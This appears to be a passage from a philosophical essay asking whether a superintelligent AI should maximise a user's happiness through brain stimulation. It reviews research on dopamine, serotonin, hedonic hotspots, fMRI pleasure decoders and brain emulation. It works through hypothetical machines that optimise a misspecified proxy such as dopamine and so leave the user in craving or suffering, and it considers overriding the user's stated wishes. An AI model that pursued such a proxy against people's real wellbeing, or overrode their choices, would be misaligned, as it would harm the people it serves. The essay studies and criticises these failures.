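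But they warn against optimising for a single proxy such as happiness, because a good life may include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering. They also distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the AI to help her act in line with her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines those goals or enforces them on her behalf. They compare an AI to a doctor or lawyer, who knows far more than the client and so gives advice, but leaves the final choice to the client. This is a better model than the parent at the fireside for what a superintelligence might owe Anna.

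On this account, the machine must leave Anna alone if she refuses, and may help her if she asks. It is less definite about someone who has never considered the question. Most people use an AI system as it comes, so its designers' idea of flourishing will influence them before they have authorised anything. Laukkonen and colleagues respond by asking for many systems and communities instead of one official view of the good life. They leave open when an AI may, for the sake of a user's long-term flourishing, resist what she says she wants.

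Consent can also conflict with itself. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. She is withdrawing her earlier consent, so the assistant has to go against one of her two instructions.

Anna's version is harder, because the electrode may prevent her from ever wanting to withdraw. Suppose she agrees to try it for a month. When the month ends, the machine asks whether she wants to stop, and she begs it to leave the current on. Her consent covered only the month, and she is asking to continue while the current is still affecting her mind. To get an answer from the person who made the agreement, the machine will have to switch the electrode off against her wishes and ask her again.

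## The hedonist objection that dopamine and serotonin are not happiness

Anna may beg the machine to leave the current on without enjoying it, just as smokers and gamblers go to great lengths for things that give them little pleasure. If so, a hedonist has no reason to approve of the electrode. A craving that never leads to pleasure does her no good, and an unpleasant one makes her worse off.

A hedonist can accept the rest of the case for the machine and object only that it measures the wrong thing. Maximising dopamine or serotonin activity might leave people craving or numb, or produce the chemical without any experience at all. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, mention experiments in which drugs made isolated slices of brain release dopamine. Nobody supposes that a slice of brain in a dish is happy, so releasing dopamine can't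 be enough for happiness.

The machine's defender can reply that dopamine might still track pleasure in a whole, waking brain. Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists thought it did.

### Rats and patients with electrodes

The idea that the brain has a pleasure switch goes back to the psychologist James Olds. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), he put a rat in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to send a quarter-second of current into its brain. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, then ran the lever experiment that Smart later drew on for his electrode operator. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the results.

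In one version of the experiment, a rat whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in the way when the rat looked out of the box, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, a rat pressed it 200 times or more in the first hour. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, reports that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

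NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that Olds and Milner inferred that the current was rewarding in itself because rats learned to press a lever for it about as readily as they did for natural rewards. That was a cautious conclusion, but two years later Olds was writing about "pleasure centers", a term the rats' behaviour doesn't justify. A rat would press the lever whether the current felt wonderful or each pulse only made it want another, as scratching can make an itch worse.

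Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in patients' brains and gave some of them a belt-worn device with several buttons, each of which stimulated a different part of the brain. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes a man with narcolepsy who said that one button felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it, and the constant pressing frustrated him. A second patient, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable. He explained that it seemed about to bring back a memory, which he could never quite grasp. A machine that measured his happiness by his choices would have given him more of that current than of any other.

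Heath's best-known patient, B-19, pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath described him as euphoric. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, points out that Heath never quotes B-19 as saying that the current felt good, only that it aroused him and made him want to press again. It is hard to conclude much from these cases because there were few patients, all of them were ill, and Heath, who was stimulating B-19 to try to change his sexual orientation, was far from neutral. Heath also said that people, unlike rats, don't stimulate themselves constantly when they already feel well.

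### Wanting without liking

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* quotes the neuroscientist Roy Wise, who proposed in the 1980s that the brain translates dopamine signals into what we experience as "pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson believed this too, until Berridge's experiments changed their minds.

To test the idea, Berridge needed a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal worked for its food, so he used facial expressions. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and so do apes, monkeys and rats. Experimenters can put a sugar solution straight into a rat's mouth, so the rat tastes it whether or not it would have gone looking for sugar.

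If dopamine produced the pleasure of sweetness, blocking it should have made the rats lick their lips less, but it didn't. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy dopamine connections, and Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in parts of the brain central to reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when sugar reached their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do.

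The rats' expressions still responded to changes in how good the food was, which suggests they were not just a reflex left over after the ability to enjoy anything had gone. The rats learned to gape at a sweet taste after training gave them an aversion to it, and they licked more when given a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without making them lick more when they tasted it.

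Robinson and Berridge call the two processes "wanting" and "liking". They use quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. Wanting in this sense is a pull towards a reward, often set off by a sight or smell associated with it. It differs from Anna's considered wish to finish her novel, which she may hold for years without feeling that pull.

The distinction also helps explain addiction. In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug, and the change can last for years. If dopamine were pleasure, these people should enjoy each dose more and be able to take less, but the reverse happens. Robinson and Berridge also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless but pressed the one for cocaine more often.

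In *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander applies this research to electrodes in the brain, using two examples from his own life. Eating one Pringle makes him want another far more, but doesn't change how good he thinks they taste. He also loved every moment of writing a novel, but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down and start. So someone who had their brain wired up could end up desperate to keep the current on without being happy.

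A hedonist might still ask whether a rat's licking is better evidence of pleasure than its lever-pressing, since both are only behaviour. The main reason to think so is that licking changes in the same way as human enjoyment. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* points out that hungry rats lick more at sweet food, just as people enjoy food more when they are hungry. Rats and people also normally dislike very salty water but like it when their bodies are short of salt. This is good evidence, but it concerns tastes, which are a small part of human happiness.

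### When people rate their own pleasure

Experiments on people can measure wanting and liking separately. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and patients often become apathetic, but Robinson and Berridge report that they still give normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, reducing dopamine through drugs or diet made people want food, cocaine or heroin less, but did not lower their ratings of how much they liked them. Raising dopamine has the opposite effect on wanting. Muehlhauser cites studies in which people whose dopamine rose more after taking a drug wanted more of it, but did not say they liked it more.

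The results from healthy volunteers are less clear. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 131 people took a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, a drug that blocks the receptors for the brain's natural opioids, or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to earn chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the arm, and rated how much they wanted each reward beforehand and how much they liked it afterwards. Neither drug changed either rating. But both reduced effort for the milk, from about 80 on placebo to about 75 with the dopamine blocker and 74 with the opioid blocker, on a scale whose maximum was the volunteer's strongest grip.

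The researchers also recorded tiny facial movements. People on the placebo tended to smile more at rewards they liked more, while those on the opioid blocker did the reverse. This is what we would expect from the rat experiments, although the result was no longer statistically significant after the usual correction for running many tests.

*Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (Soutschek, Weber and colleagues, 2021) tested the same two drugs against a placebo in 116 people, who rated how much they wanted and liked everyday objects such as candles and batteries. The opioid blocker reduced the average wanting rating from 4.9 to 4.5 but left liking unchanged. So opioids seem to affect wanting as well as liking, and a programmer can't simply replace dopamine with opioids as the chemical to maximise.

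The dopamine blocker had no clear effect on either rating in this study. The drug may have done too little to affect either, so this result isn't evidence that dopamine affects wanting but not liking. The study by Korb and colleagues is more informative, because the drug reduced effort while ratings of pleasure stayed the same. But even that drug blocks only some dopamine receptors, and we can't tell from a single dose what would happen to Anna after years of treatment.

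### Small places that amplify pleasure

If dopamine does not produce the pleasure of a sweet taste, something else must. Researchers have found several small areas of the rat brain where the right chemical makes the animals lick more at sugar. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine would use these areas, called hedonic hotspots, to add pleasure to everything people feel.

Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, found a new hedonic hotspot in a region at the base of the brain that receives signals about smell. They injected a drug that acts like a natural opioid into one side of this region and then gave the rats weak sugar water. Licking and similar reactions rose to 173 per cent of the level seen with an inactive injection. When they injected the same dose a millimetre or two further from the middle of the brain, these reactions fell to 61 per cent of that level.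 Each injection strongly activated an area about half a millimetre across.

A machine that added up opioid activity across Anna's brain would therefore make much the same mistake as one that added up dopamine, because it would count activity that reduces pleasure as well as activity that increases it. It would need data on where each chemical was acting and what else the brain was doing. The hotspot also doesn't respond only to opioids. Two other substances worked there, and one, which imitates the brain's main inhibitory chemical, nearly doubled the rats' reactions.

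The injections amplified the rats' reaction to the taste of sugar but had no visible effect without it. If human pleasure works the same way, a machine that stimulated a hotspot to make Anna happy would also have to give her something to enjoy.

Alexander quotes an explanation of why pleasure is harder to produce than desire. The brain has to activate several opioid sites together to make us like something more, but it has several separate pathways for wanting. If there are more ways to create a craving than a pleasure, an AI that tries one intervention after another and keeps whatever people work hardest to repeat will probably find a craving first.

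### Evidence that dopamine affects pleasure

The best evidence that dopamine affects pleasure comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Laura Ferreri and colleagues had 27 people listen to music on three occasions, once after taking levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, once after risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, and once after a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. Levodopa increased both the pleasure people took in the music and their motivation to hear it again, and risperidone reduced both.

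This is hard to reconcile with the claim that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure. In a summary published by the Catalan research institute ICREA, one of the researchers suggests that dopamine may play a different or additional part in abstract pleasures such as music. That is plausible, because much of the enjoyment of music comes from expecting what comes next, so wanting and liking may be harder to separate with music than with sugar. But Ferreri said in PsyPost's *Listening to the music you love will make your brain release more dopamine* (2019) that one could not conclude from the study that taking dopamine will increase a person's enjoyment of music.

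A more recent study of music, *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. The researchers scanned 15 people while they listened to pleasant music and to an unpleasantly dissonant version of it. They used a radioactive tracer that attaches to D1, a type of dopamine receptor, and should attach less when dopamine already occupies it. On average, the listeners rated the pleasant version 84 out of 100 and the dissonant one 31. The tracer attached slightly less during music than during silence, but its average binding was 1.22 for both versions.

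A machine relying on that scan could not have identified which music people were enjoying. However, 15 people is a small group, and some animal studies have found that this tracer doesn't respond to changes in dopamine. Earlier scans of a different receptor, D2, showed that people release dopamine at the emotional peaks of music. Both music experiments can be right if dopamine contributes to musical pleasure but also responds to features that pleasant and unpleasant music share.

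Longer treatment might reveal effects that a single dose does not. Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, gave healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker for seven days and a placebo for another seven. The drug raised their scores on a scale of symptoms that includes apathy, loss of pleasure and a flat expression. The abstract lists impaired "hedonic experience" among the effects, but the detailed results don't support this well. Scores for loss of pleasure did not clearly change (p = 0.35, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large). The clearest changes were in how much people spoke and showed emotion. Symptoms also rose most in people whose movements became stiffer, and stiffness could itself make a face look flat.

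There are other signs that dopamine affects how people feel. *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity in humans* found that people who took a dopamine blocker were in a worse mood than those who took a placebo. *Rewarding properties of L-Dopa in experimental parkinsonism* reports that levodopa gives some patients with Parkinson's disease feelings of pleasure and well-being, but does not lift the mood of healthy people. So the same chemical can affect people's happiness differently, depending on the state of their brains. Dopamine may matter for suffering too, since *Dopamine Precursor Depletion Influences Pain Affect Rather than Pain Sensation* links it to the emotional experience of pain rather than the physical sensation.

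Robinson and Berridge think most emotion researchers have abandoned the view that dopamine causes pleasure. They complain that some prominent addiction researchers still write as if it did, and quote a 2016 paper by Nora Volkow and colleagues that links weaker dopamine signals to a reduced capacity for pleasure. Reviews published in 2026 mostly side with Robinson and Berridge. *Neural mechanisms of food preference and reward processing*, for instance, ties dopamine more closely to the motivation to get food than to the pleasure of eating it. But that claim is about food, and Ferreri's result suggests it may not hold for every pleasure.

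The hedonist's objection doesn't depend on who wins this argument. Even if dopamine affects pleasure, it may be a poor measure of it, just as salt affects how good soup tastes but is a poor measure of how good the soup is. A defender of the machine would have to show that more dopamine still means more pleasure at levels far above natural ones. Ferreri's experiment doesn't show that, and the evidence from addiction suggests it is false.

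### Serotonin

Serotonin probably got its reputation as a happiness chemical from antidepressants. The most common ones, SSRIs, slow the removal of serotonin from the gaps between brain cells, and many people concluded that depression must be a shortage of serotonin.

Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *The Serotonin Theory of Depression*, an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews). They looked at evidence that included levels of serotonin and its breakdown products in the body, the receptors it acts on, the genes involved in removing it, and experiments that lower it through diet. They found no consistent evidence that low serotonin activity causes depression.

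Sameer Jauhar and colleagues (2023) replied in *A leaky umbrella has little value* that Moncrieff's team had made methodological errors and misinterpreted some of the evidence. They argued that serotonin is clearly involved in depression, even if depression isn't a simple shortage of it. One of their examples was that lowering serotonin through diet can bring symptoms back in people who have recovered from depression. Ruhé and colleagues had found in a 2007 meta-analysis that the same procedure usually has little effect on the mood of healthy people with no family history of the illness.

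The two sides disagree about depression, but neither gives the machine's programmers a reliable measure of happiness. If lowering serotonin barely changes the mood of most healthy people, the machine can't learn much about how happy Anna is from her serotonin level. Whether antidepressants work is a separate question, because a drug can relieve a condition without correcting a shortage, as aspirin does with headaches.

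Some people who take antidepressants say they feel less of everything, including love, excitement and grief. Goodwin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 669 patients, of whom 46 per cent reported some emotional blunting. The drugs may not cause all of this, because depression itself dulls feeling, and the patients with more blunting tended to be more depressed. But Langley and colleagues (2023) gave an SSRI to healthy volunteers for at least three weeks and found that they became less responsive to rewards in a learning task. This is what one would expect if the drug itself had some blunting effect, though being less responsive to rewards is not the same as feeling numb.

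A hedonist can still approve of emotional blunting for someone in misery. If a drug takes a depressed man from −30 units a day to −5, he is much better off, even if he no longer enjoys music. If it takes Anna from 10 units to 4, she is worse off. A machine that measures only serotonin would count both patients as successes.

The recreational drug MDMA, or ecstasy, is better evidence that serotonin contributes to happiness. It makes the brain release a lot of serotonin, and people who take it often feel euphoric and close to everyone around them. Liechti and colleagues (2000) found that these effects were much weaker in volunteers who had first taken an SSRI, which prevents MDMA from releasing serotonin. So serotonin seems to contribute to them. But Liechti and Vollenweider (2000) found that a dopamine blocker also reduced the euphoria, which suggests that serotonin doesn't produce it alone.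 SSRIs also raise serotonin without making people euphoric, so how the brain releases serotonin must matter as well as how much it releases.

The euphoria from MDMA lasts only a few hours. Curran and Travill (1997) compared people who had taken MDMA at a weekend with people who had only drunk alcohol, and the MDMA users felt distinctly low in the middle of the week. Lost sleep, all-night dancing and other substances in the pills may have been partly responsible, since Sessa and colleagues (2021) found no such drop among patients who received pure MDMA in a clinic. The machine might therefore be able to avoid this low mood. But it could not raise serotonin without limit, because too much causes agitation, tremor and fever, and can be fatal.

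Recent work does not support a single scale of happiness on which more dopamine or serotonin is better. A meta-analysis by Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025), *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, links the two chemicals to different parts of how people process rewards and punishments. It also matters where the chemicals are measured. Most of the body's serotonin is in the gut, so a badly specified machine could raise its score without affecting Anna's brain.

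### How a good proxy picks the worst option

A quantity can be a terrible guide to happiness when a machine maximises it, even if it is a good guide in ordinary life. This is a problem for the machine's programmers, who might accept that dopamine is not happiness but still use it because the two usually rise together. When Anna eats a good meal or sees a friend, for example, she probably both wants it and likes it, and her dopamine rises along with her pleasure.

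Suppose the programmers record Anna's dopamine and her felt pleasure on a thousand ordinary days, and that she reports her pleasure accurately. They scale both so that the average is 10 and the scores vary by the same amount. The correlation is 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. The best straight-line prediction of her pleasure is then

predicted pleasure = 10 + 0.9 × (dopamine score − 10)

The machine now considers four interventions. All the figures are invented, and each gives the daily result once the intervention is in place.

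| Intervention | Dopamine score | Predicted pleasure | Felt pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better job | 13 | 12.7 | 12 |
| A cure for her insomnia | 16 | 15.4 | 15 |
| An implant that amplifies liking | 30 | 28 | 100 |
| An electrode that drives dopamine | 200 | 181 | −20 |

If only the job and the insomnia cure are available, the machine correctly chooses the cure. If the liking implant is added, it correctly chooses the implant, although it greatly underestimates how good the implant feels. A programmer who tested the machine on these three options would find that it always picked the best one. But if the dopamine electrode is added, the machine chooses that, and Anna spends her days in unpleasant craving. Over forty years, the machine records 2,920,000 points of dopamine while she suffers 292,000 units of unhappiness.

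The prediction fails because it relies on data from a thousand ordinary days, all without the electrode. On those days, Anna's dopamine is high mainly when something good has happened, and the good event also gives her pleasure. The electrode raises her dopamine without the good event, and even a million more ordinary days of data would not show what happens in that case.

A better brain simulation doesn't solve the problem either if the machine uses it only to predict dopamine. The machine would correctly predict, with more certainty, that the electrode scores 200. A machine that searches through more interventions might even do more harm, because it is more likely to find one that raises the score without raising pleasure.

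The programmers could forbid any dopamine score above 16, the highest that Anna reaches on an ordinary day. This would rule out the electrode at full strength, but also the implant, which is by far the best option for her. And it wouldn't guarantee that the machine cures her insomnia, since a weak current from the electrode might also score 16. The machine would prefer the cure to the current only if its score also depended on why Anna's dopamine was high.

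### What a better measure would choose

The hedonist's objection is therefore strong against the machine as originally described. A machine that maximises dopamine or serotonin could make people miserable, so a hedonist should oppose it as firmly as Nozick would. The objection also undermines the usual picture of the blissful wirehead, since the rats that pressed the lever may not have felt any pleasure.

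But a hedonist who makes this objection could still build a machine with a better measure. It might measure the pattern of activity across the whole brain that accompanies pleasure, instead of the level of one chemical. Of the options in the table, this machine would choose the liking implant, which gives Anna 100 units a day, as much as the electrode was supposed to give her in the hedonist case for the machine. A hedonist who rejected the dopamine electrode because it made Anna unhappy can't reject the implant for that reason.

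A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay noted that the neuroscience might not help much, because someone who wanted an AI to maximise pleasure could learn about wanting and liking, then propose maximising the next thing that current neuroscience doesn't rule out. Alexander similarly warns that if we care only about liking, we may get wireheading again, with the electrode in another place.

If a hotspot only amplifies pleasures that come from elsewhere, the machine must keep giving Anna something to enjoy, but that need not be a life with friends, music and good food. A little sugar water was enough for the rats. A machine designed to produce the most pleasure with the least effort could attach a sugar drip to Anna's implant, and if she enjoyed the sugar as much as anything else, a hedonist could not object that she was missing the friends and the music.

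## Whether a simulated brain could measure happiness

To choose the liking implant over the dopamine electrode, the machine has to detect that Anna enjoys the first and merely craves the second. Her dopamine and serotonin levels won't show this. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined the kind of instrument the machine needs.

### Edgeworth's hedonimeter

Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a device that continuously measures a person's pleasure. Its pointer might stay near zero for hours and then rise sharply for a moment. A moving sheet records the pointer's height as a curve, and the person's happiness over any period is the area between the curve and the zero line. Adding up these areas for everybody, over all future time, gives the total that utilitarians want to maximise. Colander (2007) explains in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility* that Edgeworth thought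 utility was directly measurable and looked to new work in "physio-psychology" for the means.

The AI does the same sum when it adds up Anna's happiness over the rest of her life. The sum makes sense only if the curve has a true zero and equal units. Adding the area under Anna's curve to the area under her neighbour's also requires both people's units to be the same size.

Zero on a happiness scale marks an experience that is neither good nor bad. If every option involves the same people living equally long, an error in the zero does not change how the options rank, because it adds the same amount to each total. The error matters when the machine lengthens lives or creates minds. Suppose the meter reads 2 units too high, and the machine creates 200,000 simple minds, each measured at 1 unit a day. It records 200,000 units of happiness a day, but each mind's true level is −1, so together they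 suffer 200,000 units a day.

It isn't obvious where people's own zero lies. *The importance of context* describes an experiment in which volunteers rated a moderately painful stimulus as pleasant when they were relieved to have avoided something much worse. Their brains also responded less in areas associated with pain and more in an area associated with value. A hedonist can accept that the same stimulus feels good in one setting and bad in another. But a hedonimeter has to distinguish pain that has become pleasant from pain that is only better than expected, and a weaker pain response could occur in either case.

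The brain may not represent pleasure and suffering on a single scale. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* reports only one region whose activity rose steadily from unpleasant to pleasant. Other researchers have linked that region to number lines, so it may have been tracking the volunteers' sense of quantity rather than their feelings. Elsewhere, activity tracked either good feelings or bad ones. If the brain uses two separate scales, the machine needs a way to convert between them before it can subtract Anna's suffering from her pleasure.

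Equal units matter because the machine compares short, intense pleasures with long, mild ones. It can't calculate whether an hour at 100 is better than five hours at 10 unless the numbers measure amounts of pleasure and don't just rank them. Edgeworth's unit was the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice. He counted all such increases as equal, though he admitted he couldn't prove they were. People notice a few extra grams in a letter but not in a suitcase, and the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure might likewise be larger when someone is already ecstatic. His unit also leaves out differences too small to notice, which Tännsjö insists on counting.

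Time is another possible unit. If one hour of massage is as good for Anna as three hours of a film, the massage is three times as pleasant per hour. This works only if she judges by feeling alone and every hour counts equally. Edgeworth doubted that every hour does, because thoughts and feelings may pass more quickly in one hour than in another.

To compare different people's pleasures, Edgeworth assumed that a just noticeable increase has the same value whoever feels it. He conceded that we are less sure of other people's pleasures than of our own, but thought we could make up for this by taking more measurements. Averaging removes random errors but not errors that affect a whole group in the same direction. Edgeworth thought that one poet might feel more pleasure than many boors. If he had calibrated a hedonimeter on that assumption, taking more readings would not have corrected it.

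### Reading pleasure from a brain scan

Neuroscientists now build rough versions of Edgeworth's device. They record people's brain activity, usually with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen, and ask them to rate how they feel. They then fit a model that predicts the ratings from the activity, and test it on people whose data they did not use to fit it. In its simplest form, the model is

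predicted pleasure = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where each *x* is the activity in one small cube of brain and each *w* is a fitted weight. As *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* explains for a similar model of pain, researchers can apply fixed weights to a scan of somebody new and get a single number.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, scanned 58 people while a mouthpiece delivered liquid chocolate, water or capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn. The volunteers rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt throughout each 14.5-minute scan. The researchers found seven brain regions whose activity predicted both pleasure and pain, and used them to fit two models. One predicted how good or bad the person felt, and the other how strong the feeling was, whether good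 or bad.

They then tested both models on 62 other people. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.10 for how good or bad the feeling was and 0.16 for its strength. A correlation of 0.10 means the model accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A simpler model that only had to distinguish chocolate from capsaicin was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Lee and colleagues point out that they wanted to find the regions involved rather than build the most accurate predictor, and that larger samples might do better. Still, an AI shouldn't maximise a score that reflects how strong a feeling is more accurately than whether it is good, because agony is also a strong feeling.

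The study also provides little of what Edgeworth's sum requires. The correlations compare each person's better moments with that same person's worse ones, and the predictions of differences between people were not statistically significant. The researchers also converted the ratings into ranks, which keep their order but lose the distances between them. Models fitted to the original ratings did about as well, but the units of those ratings were equal only to the extent that the volunteers had used the scale evenly. Lee and colleagues suggest that future work should test whether the models respond properly to drugs, which matters if an AI could raise measured happiness by drugging people.

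Brain models can be much more accurate on an easier task. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, used data from 121 people to build a model of the distress that unpleasant pictures cause. The model distinguished strong distress from weak with 93.5 per cent accuracy in tests that included 61 other people. But it didn't respond to physical pain, so a machine that minimised this signature would have no reason to treat Anna's toothache. For a pleasant feeling, *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling* reports a correlation of 0.28 between predicted and reported pleasure when something threatening failed to arrive. That correlation is higher than 0.10, but it applies only to relief.

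What a model measures also depends on what researchers fit it to. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing brain signatures of pain could not predict how much people grimaced at painful heat, so the researchers had to fit a new one, which had little or no overlap with the others. Berridge judged his rats' pleasure by their faces, while Lee and colleagues relied on ratings. If pleasure is like pain in this respect, a hedonimeter fitted to facial expressions will differ from one fitted to ratings, and the two may recommend different drugs for Anna.

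### The state of brain simulation

All these models measure a state the brain is already in. The AI needs to know how Anna would feel before it acts, so it uses a simulation to predict her brain activity, which it then has to interpret.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer convincingly, but if you ask about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. A machine that searches for new kinds of bliss needs an emulation, because its search will constantly go beyond the data.

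Size is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, and cites an earlier model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann reports that a German team has shown that a network as large as the human cerebral cortex can run on the JUPITER supercomputer. He also quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny, who says that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain."

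Nowotny's distinction matters because nobody has the data to make such a network behave like a particular person's brain. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Nobody has recorded every electrical pulse from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond, so they omit much of what the machine would be trying to adjust.

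With present methods, mapping a brain's wiring at this level also requires cutting it into extremely thin slices after death, so the machine would have to destroy Anna's brain to find out what would make her happy.

A project at Stanford University avoids the slicing by learning from scans of living people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that the team plans to record about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. That is about 140 hours per person, which is a lot for a brain-imaging study. But a model can learn to predict scans without reproducing what causes them, so this one may share the diary model's weakness with unfamiliar drugs. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay whose author also wrote a 175-page report on the subject, predicts that the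 first human brain will run on a computer in the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

### States that nobody has rated

Suppose a superintelligence overcomes all this and has a perfect emulation of Anna's brain, along with a decoder that turns brain activity into a pleasure score and reproduces her ratings almost exactly. The programmers can check the emulation against fresh recordings of her brain, but they can check the decoder only against her ratings, which all come from experiences such as meals, films, headaches and holidays.

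The dopamine machine failed because it measured the wrong thing. A decoder that measures the right pattern of activity can still fail, because more than one formula fits the ratings. Suppose *x* is the strength of the pattern that accompanies Anna's pleasure. Her pleasure equals *x* under one formula and *x* − *x*²/400 under another.

| Strength of the pattern | Pleasure = *x* | Pleasure = *x* − *x*²/400 |
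|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,500 |

In ordinary life, Anna's pattern stays between 0 and 20, where the two formulas never differ by more than 1 unit. If her ratings vary by about 3 units for no apparent reason, a thousand ratings could easily fail to show which formula is right. A machine that uses the simple formula will push the pattern as high as it can, and at 1,000 it may be torturing her. More ratings would eventually separate these two formulas, but there are always others that agree more closely on ordinary days and diverge at higher levels.

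This matters much less to a doctor who uses the decoder to compare two painkillers, since both probably leave the patient in a state that other people have rated. But the machine chooses whichever available state scores highest, even if nobody has ever been in that state.

Researchers already face a mild form of the problem with patients who can't speak. In *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures*, Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020) took models of pain fitted to adults and applied them to newborn babies. Babies can't rate their pain, but they cry, and we have good reason to think a needle hurts them. We have no such evidence for a new form of bliss invented by a machine.

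The machine could put the simulated Anna into the new state and ask her how she feels. If the emulation is accurate, she will answer as the real Anna would. This spares the real Anna the experiment, but the machine still has only a self-report as evidence, and there are separate reasons to doubt what people say in such states.

### What a theory of pleasure would have to show

Physicists can work out the temperature at the centre of the sun without putting a thermometer there, because they have a theory of what heat is and have tested it in many other places. A hedonist can hope for a similar theory of how the brain produces pleasure. Edgeworth hoped for something like this, and thought the study of pleasure might be at the stage the study of heat was at before it became exact.

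Such a theory would have to identify what makes brain activity pleasant, not just what usually accompanies pleasure. The pleasantness of an experience should change when researchers alter only that feature, and stay the same when they alter everything else. To provide a scale with a zero and units, the theory should also explain why one state is neutral and another is twice as good as a third. It would need to predict what happens at the extremes, for example whether pleasure levels off because neurons can fire only so fast. It should also make unexpected predictions that volunteers could then confirm, such as that two pleasant drugs will cancel each other out.

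Nobody has a theory like this. Even the experiments on hedonic hotspots don't explain why activity there should feel good.

The reply is still right in principle. We can draw conclusions about states that nobody has rated, just as physicists can about temperatures that nobody has measured. But the evidence for a theory of pleasure would be weaker. Anybody with the right instruments can detect the light and particles that come from the sun, whereas every test of a theory of pleasure ultimately depends on how something feels to somebody. So a sensible hedonist would extrapolate in small steps. The machine could raise Anna's pattern from 20 to 30, compare her rating with the prediction, and continue only if they agreed. At 100, the two formulas would differ by 25 units, which she would almost certainly notice. This is slower than going straight to 1,000, and it works only while her ratings can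 be trusted.

### When the simulation has feelings of its own

The philosopher John Searle thought that a computer simulation of someone in pain would feel no pain, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach would digest nothing. Functionalists, who believe that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, think feelings are more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform.

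David Chalmers supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. If chips that did exactly the same job replaced Anna's neurons one at a time, she would behave as before and say that she felt fine. If her feelings gradually faded, she would be completely wrong about her own experience while her thinking worked perfectly, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Someone who shares Searle's view can answer that she might be wrong, or that no chip could do everything a living cell does.

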